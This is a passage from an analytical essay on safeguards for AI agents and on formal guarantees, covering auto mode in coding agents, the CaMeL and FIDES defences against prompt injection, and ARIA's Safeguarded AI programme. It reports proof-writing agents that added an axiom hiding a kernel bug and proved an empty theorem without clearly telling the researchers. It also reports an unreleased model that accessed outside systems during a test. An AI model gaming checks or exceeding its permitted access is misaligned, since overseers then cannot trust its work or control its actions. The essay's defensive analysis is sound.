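Auto mode may still be safer for users as a whole. Suppose dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, and users who leave the prompts on catch all of them. The quarter of sessions without prompts would let through 25% of dangerous commands, while auto mode would let through 17% if everyone used it. The designers of Auto GCAS reasoned in much the same way.

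In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they refused. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a language model graded the harm.

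On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, though large companies could delay the change. Users can return to manual prompts, and administrators can set the default for their organisation or disable auto mode. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review.

After users bypassed the permission prompts, the developer replaced them as the default. The replacement seems to catch more, even though nobody now approves each command, because the prompts depended on attention that people were not giving them. It also removes much of the reason to switch protection off. German insurers likewise recommend removing the reasons people bypass machine guards.

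### CaMeL and what it guarantees

AI agents also read emails, web pages and other documents that strangers can write. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in one of these, hoping the agent will follow them. Filters and warnings make this less likely to work, but they depend on a model recognising the attack. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere, presents CaMeL, which is designed to limit the damage even when a model is fooled.

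Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a group's messages and tell him that a meeting is at three o'clock. Following the description by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL would handle it like this:

1. A planning model sees the request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the messages, extracts the address and sends the note.
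2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it. Before the note goes out, a policy checks these labels and allows or refuses the action.

Text in the messages never reaches the planning model, so it cannot add a step to the program. The text could still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong address, and the labels and policies are meant to limit what can happen if it does.

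*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means that the agent stays within a plan based only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but cannot add new ones. The second is that the system enforces its security policy on every tool call. Neither part ensures that the answer is correct or that the policy is a good one.

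CaMeL's guarantee comes from its design. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and that its designers called formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks private data. Their own system has a computer-checked proof that covers the interpreter, so it comes closer to a provably safe controller.

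The guarantee also does not automatically extend to several agents that pass work to one another, even if each runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues designed an extended version for that setting. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the extended version. One member of the team, Ilia Shumailov, also helped design the original CaMeL.

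### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, agents with the extended version completed fewer tasks than undefended ones, but the loss was modest for the strongest models. The researchers ran CaMeL without any security policies because the results would have depended on which policies they chose. Their figures therefore leave out the effect of the policies, which may reduce task completion more than the rest of the system does.

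Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on simulated banking tasks. With its policies on, it completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5%) with each of two models, about half its success rate with them off. The policies did add protection. With them on, CaMeL blocked the attack in every run that finished, though many runs did not finish. With them off, one of the models still resisted 138 of the 141 harder attacks, in which the attacker's goal could fit into the agent's existing plan.

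In this test, separating the planning model from untrusted text provided most of the protection. The policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also prevented half the tasks from being completed. The ratio of attacks stopped to tasks lost depends on the particular policies, and the sample is small.

The lost tasks resemble the jobs that a machine's guard door prevents. A user may want an agent to read a bill and pay it, but a policy against payments based on untrusted documents forbids this. Garby and colleagues let their agent mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a stated purpose, much as a setup mode lets a worker run a machine with its guard door open. Their agent completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The exception weakens the protection where the agent uses it, but it is explicit, so a reviewer can find it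 in the program.

CaMeL can also waste work. It checks a policy only when the agent is about to use a tool, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert at length and is then stopped because it needs approval to disconnect a computer. Their extension checks the plan before the agent starts and asks the planning model to repair it if necessary. This check sometimes rejects a safe plan because it considers paths that the program would not take.

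### Who has adopted it

It is unclear whether any company runs CaMeL itself in a product. Adopting it means rebuilding an agent, because CaMeL replaces the usual loop where a model reads a result and decides what to do next. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which compares several defences, describes running CaMeL on all its test cases as impractical. For use in companies, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends going further and having the planning model write its programs in a language designed for security instead of restricted Python.

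Google has used part of the idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a checker, partly inspired by CaMeL, that approves or vetoes each action the browser's agent proposes. The checker sees a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. However, the planning model still reads web pages, which CaMeL would not allow, and the checker is itself a language model making a judgement. Google also added firmer limits, including restrictions on which websites the agent can act on and a list of sensitive sites that require the user's confirmation. It started with a simpler version of the website restrictions and planned to adjust them to avoid unnecessary friction.

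Google's own engineers replaced the guarantee with a weaker safeguard that was more practical. Refineries did much the same when they used predictive control without its terminal conditions. The comparison is imperfect because Chrome's agent has to work on almost any website, and nobody has shown that CaMeL could do that.

Microsoft has stayed closer to the original aim. In May 2026 it released FIDES, a related method, as an experimental option in its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, then checks the labels before the agent uses a sensitive tool. Developers have to turn it on and label their own data sources, and FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted and public. Microsoft has also built prototypes of the approach with GitHub Copilot's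 command-line agent, partly to reduce how often agents ask people for approval.

FIDES can also be too restrictive. Once an agent has read one untrusted document, FIDES treats the rest of the session as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes that document, so it may block actions unrelated to the document. Developers can let users approve blocked actions, but users who are asked often may start approving by habit, as they did in Claude Code.

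## What the pattern predicts for AI methods that promise guarantees

CaMeL and FIDES control which tools an AI agent may use and with what data. Some researchers want guarantees about much more, namely what an AI system does to the world around it. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a family of such methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
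- A safety specification defines, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world behaves like the model.

For the car approaching a wall, the world model is the equations that link speed, braking and distance, the specification is that the car must not touch the wall, and the verifier checks the proof that the car stays in the safe set. For an AI system running a power grid, the world model would have to cover weather, demand and equipment failures, and the specification might limit the probability of a blackout.

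Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes one possible design that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their joint behaviour. This is a Simplex system, so it would be cautious for the reasons given in the first section.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI*. Dalrymple first led the programme and is now its technical adviser.

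The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann writes that this was meant to build consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's proposals before letting them through. ARIA has since dropped two parts of the plan.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the work on training specialised AI systems and moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

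ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The call was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general chat interface. When ARIA planned it, ARIA thought companies might not make the riskiest models openly available, but they did. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, with goals ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Existing projects on physical systems will continue to their scheduled end.

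No gatekeeper was in service, so frustration with its caution did not cause these changes. ARIA attributes them to the pace of AI. But companies released powerful models without waiting for a guarantee, and nobody required them to. The refineries had also used predictive control for years before there was a suitable stability proof.

### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that a proof can cover symbols but not a physical machine. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%. Dickson expects guarantees about physical behaviour to cover only rough approximations of it, over short periods.

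He argues that nobody has even a rough model of many of the most serious threats. Proving a new virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single minimal cell for 20 minutes. Nobody could measure the body's starting state in enough detail either.

A reader replied in a comment on the essay that the proposals are for something narrower, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known sequences does not require a model of the human body. This is a good reply for pathogens on the list, but a machine with that proof could still make a dangerous new one.

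In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk giving his personal views, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) raises three further objections. Verification tools cannot handle even a small language model with a few billion parameters. Using a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality. Conventional software with a proof will perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

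A Simplex system avoids the problem of size because it doesn't require a proof about the network itself. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, took this approach with a neural network driving on a simulated highway. They proved which accelerations are safe and used the result to check the network's choices. They note that replacing an unsafe choice with a fallback action is conservative, because the network's second choice may have been safe. A better shield, as this kind of check is called, picks the network's most likely action among the safe ones. They also found that the simulator used to train the networks did not match the written specification behind the proof, which illustrates Hatfield-Dodds's point about world models.

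The evidence on competitiveness is more favourable to guarantees. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) trained controllers for simulated robots together with a statistical certificate that, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, the probability of breaking the specification is at most ε. The controllers were competitive with those from leading methods that offer no such certificate, but took more computing to train.

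Such certificates rely on the fact that if the true probability of a violation were above ε, the chance of seeing none in N random runs would be below (1 − ε)^N. To show with 99% confidence that violations occur in at most one run in a thousand, a controller must therefore pass about 4,600 runs, and to show at most one in a million, about 4.6 million. That is feasible in a fast simulator, but the certificate covers only situations that the simulator generates.

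Dickson also objects that people could not check whether a proof applies to the system they are using. For example, someone using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the model answering is the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this as an open problem and suggests borrowing methods from fields such as confidential computing, which protects the software running on a remote machine and provides evidence of what that software is.

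### A shield that let an AI train move

The shield in an experiment by Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, made an AI system less cautious. An image-recognition model looked for signals as a simulated train crossed a shunting yard. The team had modelled the steering system with the B method, the same approach that RATP used for line 14, and tested two safeguards:

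- The shield has a map of the signals. It ignores any signal that the AI reports elsewhere, and stops the train if the AI sees nothing where a signal should be.
- The certificate checker is a simpler vision program that rejects any sign it cannot confirm.

They ran 500 simulations of each combination:

| Safeguards | Distance travelled, in the model's units | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
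| None | 6.4 | 100% |
| Checker | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Shield | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Both | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without either safeguard, the AI soon detected a stop signal that was not there, and the train halted before it came near a real one, so its perfect safety record has no practical value. With the shield, the train made none of these false stops and travelled almost 39 times as far.

Travelling farther also exposed the train to the AI's other mistakes, and about 17% of runs with the shield reached a dangerous situation. The steering model was safe only if the AI identified everything correctly. Adding the checker made matters worse because it sometimes rejected a genuine stop signal, and the shield no longer caught that error if the signal had changed from "proceed" to "stop".

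The system fails too often for any railway to use, but the experiment shows that a formal safeguard does not always reduce performance. When an AI system is too hesitant to be useful, a shield that gives it reliable information can make it usable, and its owner has a reason to keep the shield.

### What AI-written proofs cost

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) offers a simpler explanation: verified software is rare because people had to write the proofs by hand. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel of 9,300 lines, took about 27 person-years.

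AI has greatly reduced this cost. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026), AI agents wrote the proofs for xv6, a Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The project took 102 days and less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions. Even if both researchers had worked on it full-time, they would have spent little more than half a person-year. The comparison with seL4 is rough because its theorem covers different properties.

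Smaller proofs have become cheap. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model proved all 1,325 theorems it was given about the solutions to 1,007 programming problems, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. When the VeriContest benchmark appeared in May 2026, the best model produced an accepted proof for only 14% of problems, though it had one attempt at each and used a different proof language.

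Someone still has to decide what to prove. In the VeriContest run, the benchmark supplied the specifications, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to design many of theirs. They say that changing specifications took longer than any other part of the work. Their prompts to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

The agents also found ways to finish a proof without establishing what the researchers wanted. One added an axiom that hid a bug in the kernel. A theorem about crash recovery was empty because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had noted this in a long project document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. They also found a bug in the official model of the processor because a proof failed.

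*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) distinguishes the work of producing a proof, which AI has changed, from the work needed to trust it. It also argues that verification now makes developers more productive, because they can use large amounts of AI-written code only if a machine checks it. This gives them a commercial reason to want proofs.

Making proofs easier to produce removes only some of a controller's caution. A car whose controller decides only at intervals would still need extra stopping distance even if the proof took no effort. But some caution comes from imprecise proofs. In the simulated racing car, dividing the starting positions into smaller blocks more than halved the number of times the fallback took over. If AI can write the many extra proofs that smaller blocks require, engineers can remove that part of the caution without weakening the guarantee.

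### Four predictions

The earlier cases suggest what will happen to high-assurance AI methods, which aim to prove, bound or guarantee by construction what an AI system will do. The predictions below assume these methods work well enough for someone to offer them.

**Narrow guarantees that barely inconvenience users will spread first.** Ammann's letter describes a version of the zlib compression library with a proof that decompressing a file always returns the original. The proof never makes the library refuse a request, so users have no reason to remove the library. A gatekeeper that checks everything an agent does would delay or refuse some useful actions. ARIA's move from physical systems to software fits the prediction, although ARIA gave other reasons. If companies voluntarily put general gatekeepers into wide use before verified software components became common, that would count against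 the prediction.

**Once a company uses a guarantee, it will loosen the assumptions before it drops the theorem.** A car company that assumes stronger brakes can shorten the following distance and still say that its cars obey a proved rule. The owner of an AI gatekeeper could assume less capable attackers or accept a higher probability of harm. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody outside Mobileye knows which braking values its cars use. Refineries left out the terminal conditions altogether, but that doesn't contradict the prediction because they had never adopted the guarantee. The prediction would be wrong if companies publicly gave up their proofs without changing the assumptions.

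**Legal mandates will keep safeguards in place, but companies will push for smaller margins and more exemptions.** American railways kept automatic braking, reduced its margin and sought permission for outages. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes outlawing artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, much as drugs without such bounds are illegal. Under such a law, the main disputes would probably be over the size of the bound, who calculates it and which systems it covers.

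Coverage is already a question under existing rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May to align the company's practices with new laws in California and the EU, covers models it has released but only some risks from models it uses internally. OpenAI says its own policies go further than the law, and its *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. So a company can support a mandate and still have an interest in where its limits are set. The prediction would fail if a strict mandate stayed in force for years, through several costly delays, without pressure changing its thresholds or scope, or if companies routinely switched off the required safeguards despite enforcement.

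**AI-written proofs will make guarantees easier to produce, but most of the caution that comes from uncertainty will remain.** Fast adoption of verified software would not show whether this is right or whether handwritten proofs were the only real obstacle, because a proof about code need not make the program more restrictive. Robot cells would be a better test, since the people who build them complain about stopping distances and speed limits. If factories widely adopted proved controllers as soon as proofs became easy to produce, without better sensors or smaller margins, the caution would have mattered less than the earlier cases suggest.

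### Where the comparison with machines is weak

Users of a hosted AI model cannot remove a filter from the provider's servers the way a factory worker can tamper with a door switch, so bypassing should be rarer than in factories. They can still move to a less restrictive provider or run a model on their own computers, so some of the pressure to loosen the filter reaches the provider as lost business. But the provider's own staff, like the operators at Bayer, may have both a deadline and access to the controls.

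People also have little chance to learn whether a safeguard against rare catastrophes is worth keeping. The railway engineers could use two years of recorded overruns and accidents to estimate how much margin they needed. Suppose an AI safeguard prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen once in 50 years on average. Without the safeguard, there would be a 90% chance of going five years without the disaster. A company that removed the safeguard could easily conclude that it had never been necessary. Near misses can help, but only if the company detects and reports them.

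The third weakness is the lack of a usable world model for systems such as chatbots. Engineers may argue about how hard a car can brake, but they agree on the equations, and nobody has comparable equations for how a chatbot's answer affects its readers. A proof that assumed the worst about every reader would require the system to refuse nearly everything, while one that assumed good behaviour would guarantee little. Until researchers have a usable model, they may not be able to choose between smaller and larger margins, the choice that decided many of the earlier cases. This problem is much smaller for software, where engineers can often describe the permitted actions exactly.

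Even an exact specification can fail to require that a system be useful. The theorem about xv6 only limits what the system may print, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it responds. Anyone who buys an AI system with a guarantee will need a similar check, or they may get one that meets its guarantee without being useful, like the train that stopped after 6.4 units.

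### OpenAI's paused training run

OpenAI's pause of a training run in August 2026 is evidence that a company will accept delay for safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the run was OpenAI's largest planned use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and the company paused it while strengthening its safeguards. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test. OpenAI also said it was rewriting its outdated safety rules and tightening the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems.

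The pause is evidence against the view that commercial pressure always wins. It is weaker evidence about lasting restrictions, because the company can restart the run once it considers the new safeguards adequate.

The burden also fell on OpenAI during development, whereas a guard door or a permission prompt interrupts users every day. OpenAI would have taken much of the blame if a model had caused harm. Companies may therefore accept a pause in development more readily than a check that slows every task afterwards.

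OpenAI also controls the standard its models must meet. Its *Preparedness Framework* forbids releasing highly capable models until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For models that reach a still higher threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group advises on what is sufficient, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. If the company keeps the same thresholds through several expensive delays, the prediction that owners loosen their assumptions will look weaker. To check this, outsiders would need to know which conditions OpenAI set for resuming the run and whether its rewritten rules keep the old thresholds.
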